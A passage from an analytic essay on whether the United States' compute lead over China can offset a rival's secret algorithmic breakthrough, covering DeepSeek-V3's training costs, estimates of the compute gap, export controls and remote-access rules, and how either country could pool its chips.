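The compute lead R counts chips by their processing capacity, but a method's gains may depend on other properties of the chips. FlashAttention scarcely changed the number of calculations in Sanderson's experiment, yet it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 by moving less data between a GPU's fast and slow memory. The same code might save no time on a chip with a different memory layout.

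If a Chinese laboratory found a comparable trick for Chinese chips, American firms could learn every detail of it and still gain little. The formula for fading methods applies here too, with g_r as the gain on the rival's chips and g_s as the gain on the state's. A method that gave the rival a threefold gain and the state none would cut a tenfold lead to 3.3 to 1, and copying the method would not restore the lead.

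*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points out that optimizations for particular hardware always reach a ceiling, since a chip cannot be busy more than 100 percent of the time. Its author guesses that they could make a crude first version of the software 20 times as efficient, and that a gain of about threefold could remain once engineers have made the easy fixes. A large compute lead should be enough to withstand a threefold gain by a rival. A laboratory that has only just moved to unfamiliar chips has more to gain, but much of that gain would bring it up to its rivals' existing efficiency.

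A new design that ran well only on a kind of chip the state did not own would be more serious. Mixture-of-experts models already depend somewhat on the type of hardware, because they need a lot of memory and fast connections between chips for each calculation. If a breakthrough depended on it much more, the relevant lead would be the ratio of the state's suitable chips to the rival's, which might be far below R. The state's existing chips would still give it a margin until it copied the breakthrough. After that, recovery would take as long as making or buying new hardware. A method that only saves memory is less of a problem, since it also runs on chips that have plenty.

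### A method that depends on data or people

Some improvements come mostly from better training data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined model designs published from 2019 to 2025 with public text datasets from the same years. At 10^19 operations, better data cut the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. The experimenters warn that data quality may matter less in larger models, which have room to absorb poor text along with good.

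A state can learn about such a method without being able to use it right away. Suppose a rival's breakthrough came from paying thousands of engineers and doctors to write out their reasoning and correct a model's answers. The state might learn this from one informant and still need months to collect similar material, and a hundred thousand extra chips would not make its experts write faster. While the method is secret, the state's compute lead still offsets the rival's gain as long as that gain is smaller than R. Once the state learns the method, its lead helps only as quickly as it can gather its own data.

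Compute can replace some of the human work, because models running on chips can produce practice problems and grade answers. Nobody knows how much of the work it can replace. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is skeptical that data shortages are severe enough to stop AI progress from accelerating, although it expects shortages to slow progress. That suggests the side with more compute would take longer to copy a rival's breakthrough but would eventually recover.

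### An ability that no older method reaches

A new method can also do something that its predecessors cannot do at any scale, in which case a compute lead cannot make up for lacking it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists long step-by-step reasoning and training on human preferences among the advances that efficiency figures do not really capture.

Once the state has copied the breakthrough, the value of its compute lead depends on how much the new method improves with extra compute, and the old method's record is a poor guide to that. If doubling compute improved the new method as much as a thousandfold increase improves the old one, the lead would be worth more than it is now. If the new method needed hardly any compute, the lead would not improve the quality of the state's models.

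*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* predicts that a later kind of AI could go from untrained to human-level general ability with very little compute. An earlier essay, *Foom & Doom 1*, describes the "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, in which a small team's system improves itself to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or perhaps months. In that scenario, a state with a hundred times its rival's chips could still lose decisively before it copied the method.

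One objection is that somebody would probably have already found a powerful method that needs little compute, given the money at stake. The objection has some force, although people can overlook simple ideas for a long time, as they did with wheeled suitcases. The largest gains in language models needed scale, which is also evidence against such a breakthrough. But it is much weaker evidence about methods that might replace language models.

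### Compute for running models

Even if extra training compute stops improving a model, a state with ten times its rival's chips can still run ten times as many copies, an advantage Heim stressed. For work that divides into separate jobs, such as answering customers or searching different programs for security flaws, ten times the copies do about ten times the work. The advantage is smaller when the copies must cooperate, as in research.

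The state could also run the same number of copies and let each reason for ten times as long. Gundlach and colleagues adopt the hypothesis that compute used to run a model can replace compute used to train it, so that doubling one and halving the other leaves performance unchanged. If so, ten times the reasoning would cut a model's avoidable loss by 30 percent, the same as ten times the training. Longer reasoning would therefore have the same diminishing returns as more training, while running more copies would avoid them as long as there was enough separate work for each copy.

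Developers already treat the compute used to run models as scarce. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast article, they train leading models on up to 100 times more data, relative to model size, than would be best if only training compute mattered. This keeps the models smaller, so they need less compute to run, both when serving customers and during reinforcement learning.

A secret method for running models with less compute can cancel this advantage until the state has it too, and the savings can be large. In its original 2019 test, multi-query attention barely changed training speed but cut the time a translation model took to generate each token from 46 microseconds to 3.8, a twelvefold speedup. A rival that alone had a speedup of that size could run slightly more copies of a model than a state with ten times as many chips.

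## Whether a state with less compute could find the breakthrough first

A state needs to hedge against a rival's secret discovery only if the rival might make it first. Researchers find new methods by running experiments, which use chips, so a state with more compute should expect to make most of the discoveries itself. If so, its compute lead makes surprises rarer as well as less damaging.

### How a compute lead changes the odds

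Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the training runs behind released models accounted for 9.6 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. Much of the rest paid for experiments. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, while Z.ai and MiniMax, both Chinese, spent $216 million and $141 million over twelve months. A company that follows the leaders can skip some of the testing by learning from them which ideas work, but a company that wants to be first doesn't have that option.

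Suppose a state and its rival are looking for the same breakthroughs, and each side's chance of finding one first is proportional to its research speed. If speed were proportional to compute, a rival with a tenth of the state's compute would be first to one breakthrough in eleven. Speed probably rises more slowly than that. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast. If the same relationship holds at larger ratios, ten times the compute makes research a little over three times as fast, and the rival would be first to nearly one breakthrough in four. Over ten independent breakthroughs, the rival would probably be first to at least one, with a 61 percent chance if speed is proportional to compute and a 93 percent chance if it follows Parrack's estimate.

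The record so far favors the side with more compute. Epoch AI notes that Transformer-based language models, the laws relating performance to scale, and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. Such companies can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. However, a company whose training runs are many times larger loses many times more when a risky idea fails, so it may keep to proven methods while a smaller company takes more risks. The Epoch AI article still argues that companies with more compute are likely to innovate faster.

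Josephson adds that a laboratory with few chips may overlook methods that need a lot of compute, because small tests do not show their value. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few experiments now approach the scale of the largest training runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory used dozens or hundreds of H100s, the Nvidia chip American companies were using at the time, far more than most researchers could get.

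### A catalogue of past innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives direct evidence on how much compute past discoveries took. It lists 36 innovations in pretraining, the main training run, that Meta used in its Llama 3 models or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the arithmetic operations used by the experiments in the original paper. Where he could, he also recorded the speed of the hardware.

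| Innovation | Year | Operations in the original experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 |
| Rebalancing of model size and data | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek's latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 |

Barnett also found that about half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible if a regulator had limited each project to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or to eight H100s. Nine needed almost no computation because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and can be checked without training a whole model, although testing them can take many chips at once. Barnett concludes that caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states, which already have enough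 hardware.

The Transformer is the hardest case for the view that a compute lead prevents surprises. Its inventors worked at Google, but they trained every model in the paper on one machine with eight chips. Its advantage over the LSTM grows with scale but was already visible in the tiny training runs described earlier. A method can therefore take little compute to find and still mostly benefit whoever has the most chips. This helps the hedge, but a laboratory with little compute could still find such a method first.

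A catalogue of published successes understates the compute needed for discovery. It leaves out failed experiments, which Barnett says could account for a great deal of compute, and the later work of confirming that a method still helps in large models. It also leaves out whatever OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have found and kept private, and everything after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. It counts the Transformer as one innovation, the same as a minor change to how a model splits up text. However, it could overstate the compute needed for some discoveries, because researchers with less compute would have economized and might have kept some of the experiments above the cap under it.

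The cap also applies to each innovation separately, so the exercise is a poor guide to how quickly a state would find innovations. The compute that new innovations require has been growing 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett projects that by 2028 the typical one will take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s. Those chips would need twelve days at full speed, or about a month if they were busy a third of the time. A rival with 10,000 such chips for research would have enough compute for any single discovery, but it could test only ten ideas of that size a month, while a state with 100,000 could test a hundred.

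Recent innovations in the list fit this pattern. DeepSeek made five of them, and four of those five are among the eight that used the most compute. Two-thirds of the 36 came wholly or partly from the United States and a sixth from China. Barnett thinks even a sixth overstates China's share, because developers tend to cite their own work.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, a month before R1, and many people took it as proof that a laboratory with few chips could compete with the leaders. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.788 million GPU-hours for the final training run, on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the run cost $5.576 million. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours on the better H100 to train Llama 3.1 405B, which, as Sanderson and colleagues point out, performed about as well as V3 or worse.

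Most of that elevenfold difference comes from one design choice. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for any one token (a word or part of a word). *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) puts its training compute at about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for the Llama model, which uses all its parameters for every token. DeepSeek improved the mixture-of-experts design, the main source of its compute savings, but other researchers had published versions of it years before.

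As DeepSeek stated, the $5.576 million also excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. If the final run used the same share of research compute as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the whole effort cost $25 million to $58 million. Owning the chips costs much more. CSIS cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent $1.63 billion on servers. High-Flyer already had more than 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips by mid-2022, when only four other companies in China had as many. DeepSeek had little compute compared with OpenAI, but much more than a small team would have.

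Some of DeepSeek's techniques respond directly to the limits of its hardware. To comply with American export rules, Nvidia designed the H800 with slower links between the chips in a server, cutting their speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. Slower links particularly hurt mixture-of-experts models such as V3, in which sending data between chips would have taken about as long as the computing. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that keeps the chips computing while data is in transit, and they restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. They also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halves the memory required. Before the full run, they tested this change on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters and found that it reduced accuracy by less than 0.25 percent.

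Much of this work made up for a handicap that American laboratories did not have. They would gain less from copying the server restriction, for instance, because their chips had faster links. The restriction reduced DeepSeek's disadvantage without putting it ahead of them.

Latent attention is a better example of what a state might miss. It compresses the data a model stores about the text it has already read, so that V3 stores 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for the Llama model, and it would be useful on any chip. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, confirmed in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, that the idea came from a young researcher studying how attention methods had evolved. A team then spent months making it work. Coming up with the idea didn't require a cluster, but the experiments that established it took nearly 4,000 times as many operations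 as those for the Transformer.

Liang did not think scarcity had helped. He said money had never been the company's problem, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." He also estimated that the best Chinese laboratories needed up to four times as much compute as the world's best to get the same result. CSIS attributes that gap to the H800, but in the translated interview Liang attributes half of it to model design and training methods and half to less efficient use of data. If he was right, China was behind in methods as well as chips. By the earlier arithmetic, a rival that starts out four times less efficient needs a 40-fold efficiency gain, rather than a tenfold one, to cancel a tenfold compute lead.

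### Does scarcity produce better methods?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may be speeding up Chinese progress. Engineers with plenty of chips feel little pressure to use them well, while DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not win by adding hardware, so they looked for efficient ways to train. If this is true, it is a serious problem for the hedge, because the compute lead itself would make a rival's surprise breakthrough more likely.

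Gregory Allen replies in the CSIS report that every leading company in both countries was already pursuing efficiency and had strong financial reasons to do so. High-Flyer was obsessed with efficiency before the controls existed, and DeepSeek's gains continued an old trend. He also asks how far ahead China might be with unrestricted chips. In early 2025 the largest American cluster had 200,000 H100s, and nobody knows what DeepSeek's researchers would have done with that many. Lin and Heim, writing for RAND, accept that scarcity may encourage work on efficiency but stress that it also limits how much a laboratory can test and scale up. They argue that if less compute led to better innovation, startups with few chips would lead the field, but such startups do not lead it.

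That last argument is weaker than it seems, because startups are also short of money, data and experienced staff. The Brookings argument has the same weakness, because it rests mainly on one unusually well-equipped company. Neither side can observe how the same Chinese laboratories would have performed without export controls.

A shortage of compute probably slows discovery overall, for the reasons Lin and Heim give, while shifting more of the remaining effort toward saving compute. Barnett thinks strict caps could plausibly shift research this way, and that the resulting methods would be most useful for systems that need less compute to train. A state with a large compute lead gains least from copying such methods. A rival short of chips may therefore make fewer unexpected breakthroughs, but a larger share of them would be the kind the hedge protects against least.

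### What Chinese laboratories worked on in 2026

Evidence from 2026 supports the claim that scarce compute steers research toward efficiency. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a US House committee, says that efficiency is much more central to research in Chinese laboratories than in American ones, "largely out of necessity". DeepSeek and Moonshot had developed new forms of attention that use less compute and memory, and Alibaba had pushed hard to store models in 4-bit numbers. Chan also thought the export controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term. Huxiu's *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026), an account of visits by American AI professionals to 14 Chinese laboratories, reports that several of the laboratories accept only changes that raise efficiency by at least 20 percent. That rule suits a laboratory that needs quick gains, but it would screen out an idea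 whose benefits appear only at a larger scale.

According to the same article, Chinese laboratories get four to seven times more out of each unit of compute than the usual scaling laws predict. The estimate is based on a calculation that a country with an eighth of the American compute should be more than two years behind, whereas the actual lag is six to eight months. But if both countries' effective compute grows about twelvefold a year, as estimated earlier, an eightfold deficit should produce a lag of only about ten months. That leaves a 1.5- to 2.3-fold difference in efficiency to explain, and training on the outputs of American models could account for it.

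Chinese researchers are divided. Lin Junyang, who worked on Alibaba's Qwen models, said in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* that American companies put a huge amount of compute into next-generation research, while Alibaba used most of its compute to meet delivery commitments. He wondered whether companies with more chips or those with fewer drive innovation, and said that those with more sometimes waste them. According to Geopolitechs' *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, he also said the compute shortage forces Chinese teams to optimize in ways they otherwise would not.

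MiniMax shows how large such optimizations can be. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the company's founder, Yan Junjie, gave its new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and blamed limited computing power. His team had redesigned everything from the model to the hardware it runs on, and he put the overall efficiency gain at 55-fold in two months. A gain of that size would outweigh any plausible American compute lead if no one else had made a similar one. But Yan was comparing M4 with MiniMax's own earlier system, so the figure does not show that the company had overtaken anyone, and he still considered compute the main constraint.

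Liang's view had shifted somewhat by 2026. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* describes minutes of an investor meeting in which he attributed every Chinese shortfall, in talent as well as models, to compute. He put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders, with about a twentieth of their computing power. DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes. In an unofficial recording, translated in Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, he claims a real cost advantage because American companies do not have to economize and so never learn how. This is close to the Brookings argument. Liang is well placed to know, but he was also asking investors for money.

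### When AI systems do the research

In the same recording, Liang says that exploratory research needs very few chips and that "what it needs is ideas". This is the best case for a laboratory with few chips, but it may not last. Human researchers can come up with ideas without using compute. When AI systems propose methods, write the code and analyze the results, coming up with ideas uses chips too, and the state with more chips can run more of these systems. Epoch AI expects that this could widen the gap between laboratories with many chips and those with few, even if the difference in compute stays the same.

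DeepSeek is also turning to AI to speed up its research. Liang says the company's main goal for each model is now to speed up work on the next, and he is quite certain that it needs AI's help to reach human-level AI. This makes a Chinese laboratory's chances of discovery depend more on how many chips it has than they did when a young researcher's idea could start a project. The advantage of the side with more compute should still be less than proportional to its compute, as in research today.

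The exception would be a discovery that made AI researchers much better. Liang's main candidate is continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after training ends. He says nobody has found a method that works, and that such a method would greatly speed up DeepSeek's research. A laboratory that found one first and kept it secret would need fewer chips than its competitors to make the next discovery.

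## How large the American compute lead is and how much of it is usable

The hedge requires a compute lead that is large and that the state can use. Nearly every recent estimate gives the United States several times China's compute, but the published ratios range from about 2 to 1 to 14 to 1, mostly because analysts measure different things.

*How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (Pilz and Khan, December 2026) estimates that the five leading American developers have on average about ten times the compute of the five leading Chinese ones, with an 80 percent interval of 6 to 18. It puts the national lead at about 11 to 1 by the location of data centers, 8.1 to 1 by the home country of whoever uses the chips, and 6.2 to 1 by memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can fetch stored data.

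Other studies use cruder or narrower measures. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected how many AI chips each country would have at the end of 2025. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) measured the electrical capacity of data centers. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compared one of China's largest AI sites with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

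| Estimate | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Cottier and Bye | One large site in each country | 14 to 1 |
| Pilz and Khan | Chips by location | 11 to 1 |
| Pilz and Khan | Average of top five developers | 10 to 1 |
| Parrack | National compute | 9 to 1 |
| Pilz and Khan | Chips by user's home country | 8.1 to 1 |
| Freedom Frequency | National compute | 7 to 1 |
| Pilz and Khan | Memory bandwidth | 6.2 to 1 |
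| Parrack | One leading laboratory in each country | 3.5 to 1 |
| CSIS | Number of AI chips | 3.1 to 1 |
| Everlyn and colleagues | Power capacity of all data centers | 2.3 to 1 |

The CSIS ratio is low because it gives every chip the same weight. It compares 14.3 million American chips with 4.6 million Chinese ones, and about 1.9 million of the Chinese chips are H20s and similar models that Nvidia slowed down to satisfy export rules. An H20 has roughly 15 percent of the processing speed of an H100, so 1.9 million of them have the combined processing speed of fewer than 300,000 H100s. If the average American chip were three times as fast as the average Chinese one, the CSIS count would imply a lead of about 9 to 1, in line with the better estimates.

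The H20 also helps explain why the lead is smaller in memory bandwidth, because it has slightly more bandwidth than the H100. A chip answering a user's question often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating, so the 6.2 to 1 ratio is probably the better guide to how many copies of a model each country can run, and the higher ratios are better guides to training.

Data-center power is a poor proxy for AI compute because most of the data centers counted also house ordinary servers. But it does suggest that China could house and power many more AI chips if it could get them. Even China's data-center power capacity was uncertain until recently, with published estimates differing by a factor of 15, according to Everlyn and colleagues.

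Cottier and Bye used satellite pictures of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia to count the cooling units on each building and estimate how much heat they could remove. They then used Huawei's chip sales to infer what was inside. They estimate that the campus holds 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. An H100 equivalent is the processing capacity of one H100, and they put Nvidia's newer B300 at about 2.5. Across that interval, the ratio of Colossus 2's capacity to Horinger's ranges from 8 to 1 to 31 to 1. Comparing two sites is also a better measure of how much each country concentrates its chips than of how many it has.

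Pilz and Khan's tenfold gap between developers is hard to reconcile with Parrack's 3.5-fold gap, which lies outside their interval. In an average over five companies, one as large as Google could pull the American figure well above that of a typical leading laboratory. Parrack may also have had an unusually well-equipped Chinese company in mind. The difference matters for the hedge because a secret fivefold algorithmic gain would more than offset a 3.5-fold compute lead but not a tenfold one.

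### American chips in Chinese use

Pilz and Khan's estimate of the American compute lead drops from 11 times to 8.1 times when they count compute by user instead of by location, partly because Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries. If the American total were the same on both counts, the drop would mean that rentals add a little over a third to the compute inside China.

Nobody outside the cloud companies has a good figure for how much foreign compute China rents. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts Chinese remote access to foreign clouds at about a million H100 equivalents in 2026 and expects 2.8 million by the end of 2027. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million. The upper end is the 16 million H100 equivalents owned by the main American cloud providers,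 about 80 percent of the world's advanced AI compute, minus what American laboratories rent. Since these providers have many other customers, the true number is probably far below 9 million, but if it were that high, the American lead would largely disappear.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents reached China in violation of export controls through 2025. Indictments and investigative reporting document nearly 300,000, about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself. The median estimate of 660,000 would be a third of China's total compute.

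These figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100 equivalents from legal purchases and its own factories, and nearly 1.9 million with the median estimate of smuggling included. If the larger total corresponds to a 10 to 1 American lead, the lead would be 12.5 to 1 under the low smuggling estimate and 6.6 to 1 under the high one. The CSIS count leaves out smuggled chips and foreign clouds.

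The US government has also deliberately narrowed the lead by approving sales to China of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that the policy gives China high-end chips it would not otherwise have and makes export controls harder to enforce.

### What Huawei can add

China's own chips contribute much less. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output. Its new Ascend 950 has about a seventh of the throughput of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (CFR) uses the two companies' published plans to project that the best American chips will be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027.

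Huawei's main obstacle is manufacturing. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes its chips, cannot pack transistors as tightly as Nvidia's supplier TSMC, because export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. Somala and Bye doubt that Chinese replacements for those machines will arrive before 2030. Huawei plans to compensate with bigger chips, with designs that favor the shorter number formats AI developers increasingly use, and with systems that link 8,192 chips. Nvidia links only 72 in a rack but gives every pair a full-speed connection, which Huawei cannot afford to do for thousands. Huawei also intends to stack layers of circuitry from 2030, about two years after Nvidia is due to start.

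If China had to rely on Huawei alone, the American lead would move toward 25 to 1 or more, since Google and other American companies make chips too. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* points out that the leading Chinese developers still depend mainly on Nvidia, which makes the lead much smaller. Its size therefore depends partly on US government policy.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

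Until late 2026, American law restricted the shipment of advanced chips to China but did little about renting them. A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in force since November 19, addresses renting. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the shipment limits.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires exporters to get a license if they know their chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is 12 million points of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, a trivial number for a leading developer. Sites that share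 work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the requirement by spreading a Chinese customer over several buildings. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating there. Rhodium Group traces the attention on Southeast Asia to reports in November that Commerce had paused an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the bureau. Megaspeed is a Singapore company suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Commerce put it and six other companies from the region on its trade blacklist on November 23.

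Since the rule regulates exports and transfers abroad, it seems not to cover chips that stay in the United States. Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned in May that closing only the foreign route would encourage Chinese firms to rent from data centers in the United States. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would cover both routes by redefining an export to include remote access.

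Washington can cut off access to American chips that China rents, but not to chips that China owns, so in an open confrontation the 11 to 1 ratio by location would be more relevant than the 8.1 to 1 ratio by user. But an unobserved breakthrough would give Washington no reason to cut off access, and a Chinese laboratory could run its secret method on rented American chips for as long as nobody suspected it.

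### Ten to one, divided by five

The chips in the American total belong to competing companies. In 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that Google, probably the company with the most compute, had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute and did not use all of it for AI. It estimated that OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. China as a whole had about 15 percent, and in the group's scenario it gathers two-thirds of that into one national effort. That effort would have about 10 percent of the world's compute, as much as the high estimate for OpenAI, even though the United States as a whole had five times as much as China.

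CSIS's central argument is that China does not need parity in chips if it can give one laboratory enough to match the American leaders. It judged that China could already match clusters of 100,000 chips and perhaps keep up as they grew to 300,000 or 500,000. American clusters have since grown beyond that range. Colossus 2 has a capacity of about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, roughly 14 times that of Horinger, and matching it would have taken more than half of all the compute China had at the end of 2025. CSIS expected patchwork clusters to fail once a single model required millions of chips.

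Companies also need much of their compute to serve customers, and little of it is idle. CNAS (2026) calls chip production a binding constraint on how fast anyone can build, since new factories take years. Any large new project must therefore take chips from other uses.

An example shows how much these two facts can matter. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10, divided equally among five firms in each country. Each American firm then has 20 units and each Chinese firm has 2. If China pools its compute, its single program has 10. Suppose also that each American firm reserves half its chips for customers, while the Chinese program reserves only a fifth for running its models. Each American firm then has 10 units left, and the Chinese program has 8.

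| Arrangement | Largest American project | Largest Chinese project | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five firms in each country | 20 | 2 | 10 to 1 |
| China pools, the United States does not | 20 | 10 | 2 to 1 |
| The same, after setting aside chips for running models | 10 | 8 | 1.25 to 1 |
| American firms pool what remains | 50 | 8 | 6.25 to 1 |

In the third case, a secret method with a gain of only 1.25 is enough to bring the Chinese program level with each American firm. With a threefold gain, its effective compute is 24, against 10 for any American firm. When the American firms copy the method, each rises to 30 and again leads by 1.25 to 1. To regain its tenfold national lead at the frontier, a state therefore has to combine its firms' chips as well as learn the method.

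The case for pooling is weaker for research than for a single huge training run. If research speed rises with compute as Parrack estimates, five times the compute would make research only about 2.3 times as fast, while five separate firms would try different ideas. A merged project might gain little speed and lose some of that variety.

For running models, the national total matters, regardless of who owns the chips. Assuming a national lead of 9 to 1, Parrack calculates that if China used half its compute for research, one American laboratory could match that and leave the United States with about 17 times as much compute as China for everything else. If five laboratories each matched it, the figure would fall to 13.

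Parrack's essay, which considers whether the United States has room to slow its frontier research on safety grounds, suggests that American laboratories could set their research spending at, for example, twice China's and use the rest of their chips for deployment, safety and security. This would also help the hedge, because the chips outside research would serve as a reserve. If a Chinese breakthrough came to light, the laboratories could move chips from serving customers to training without waiting for new ones, though they would lose some revenue.

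### How the government could redirect private compute

The least coercive way to get compute is to pay for it. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed when estimating its own costs, 100,000 H100s for six months would cost about $870 million, a small sum for a defense budget. But when chips are scarce, other customers may already have contracts for them.

The Defense Production Act of 1950, written for this kind of shortage, lets the president require a company to accept a contract that serves national defense and fill it ahead of other orders. The government could use such an order to get computing capacity from Amazon or Microsoft before their other customers, though it would still pay for what it used. In 2020 the Trump administration invoked the act to get General Motors to make ventilators.

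The act also gives the president a broader power to allocate materials, services and facilities. Before controlling how a material reaches the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. Companies could challenge such an order, and Congress has to renew these powers periodically. Outright seizure would be harder, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

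Companies could also pool their chips by agreement. The same act gives firms that cooperate under a voluntary agreement with the government a defense against antitrust claims, which would matter if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic worked on one project.

None of this gives the United States a standing arrangement for combining most of its compute, and legal authority would not solve the engineering problems. Google's own chips need different software from Nvidia's, and a cluster in Texas and one in Ohio cannot work as a single machine without much faster connections and new training methods. If the government began planning only after it discovered the rival's breakthrough, it would probably need months to combine the compute. It could shorten that delay by agreeing on terms with the companies and testing the software on a small scale beforehand.

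### Whether China can pool its own

China is better prepared than the United States to coordinate its computing power. In 2022 it launched the National Unified Computing Power Network, which is meant to pool computing across the country much like an electrical grid. CSIS reports a target of 300 exaflops by 2025, with 60 percent of it in designated hubs. It calculates that the five main American laboratories had about 30 times that much at the end of 2024, counting only their Nvidia H100s and equivalents, though it suspects that China may have chosen a modest target to avoid alarming Washington. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang could coordinate much of the effort, because he directs money for semiconductors and runs the Communist Party commission that has overseen science policy since 2023.

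Some of China's compute would be hard to pool. The stock includes several kinds of Nvidia chip as well as Huawei's, and training code written for one needs extensive rework to run on another. The compute is also spread out. Everlyn and colleagues tracked more than 1,000 data centers and over 60 operators, although the largest tenant alone leases a fifth of the country's capacity. An order from Beijing would not reach the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In the worked example, if 3 of China's 10 units were abroad and unavailable, the pooled program would have 7, and an American firm with 20 would lead by nearly 3 to 1.

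Pooling could also happen unnoticed. Analysts found Horinger because cooling towers are visible from space, but reassigning existing clusters to one team changes little on the ground. CSIS adds that China could hide new clusters at aluminum smelters, where heavy power use looks normal, and that the United States might learn of major advances only one or two years later. The errors from missing both pooling and an algorithmic advance would multiply. If Washington assumed that five Chinese firms split the country's compute equally when one program controlled all of it, and that program also had a secret method that tripled its compute efficiency, Washington would underestimate the program's effective compute by a factor of 15.

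### How long the lead might last

American companies are outspending Chinese ones for now. Chan notes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba has announced $53 billion over three years. Cottier and Bye expect China's Horinger to stay far behind xAI's Colossus 2 until at least 2028, and Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia through 2030.

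Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition as tightening constraints on the American buildout. These constrain China less, so it might build faster if it ever solved its chip shortage.

The American lead depends heavily on policy in Rhodium Group's projections to 2030, which compare the compute installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms. If Washington channels Chinese renters through American cloud companies, the lead peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027 and falls by 2030 to 5 to 1, or to 3 to 1 if China also succeeds in expanding its own chip production. If Washington enforces strict controls on rentals and smuggling and stops licensing H200s, the lead reaches 12 to 1 in 2027. By 2030 it is 17 to 1 if Chinese chip factories do badly and 5 to 1 if they do well.

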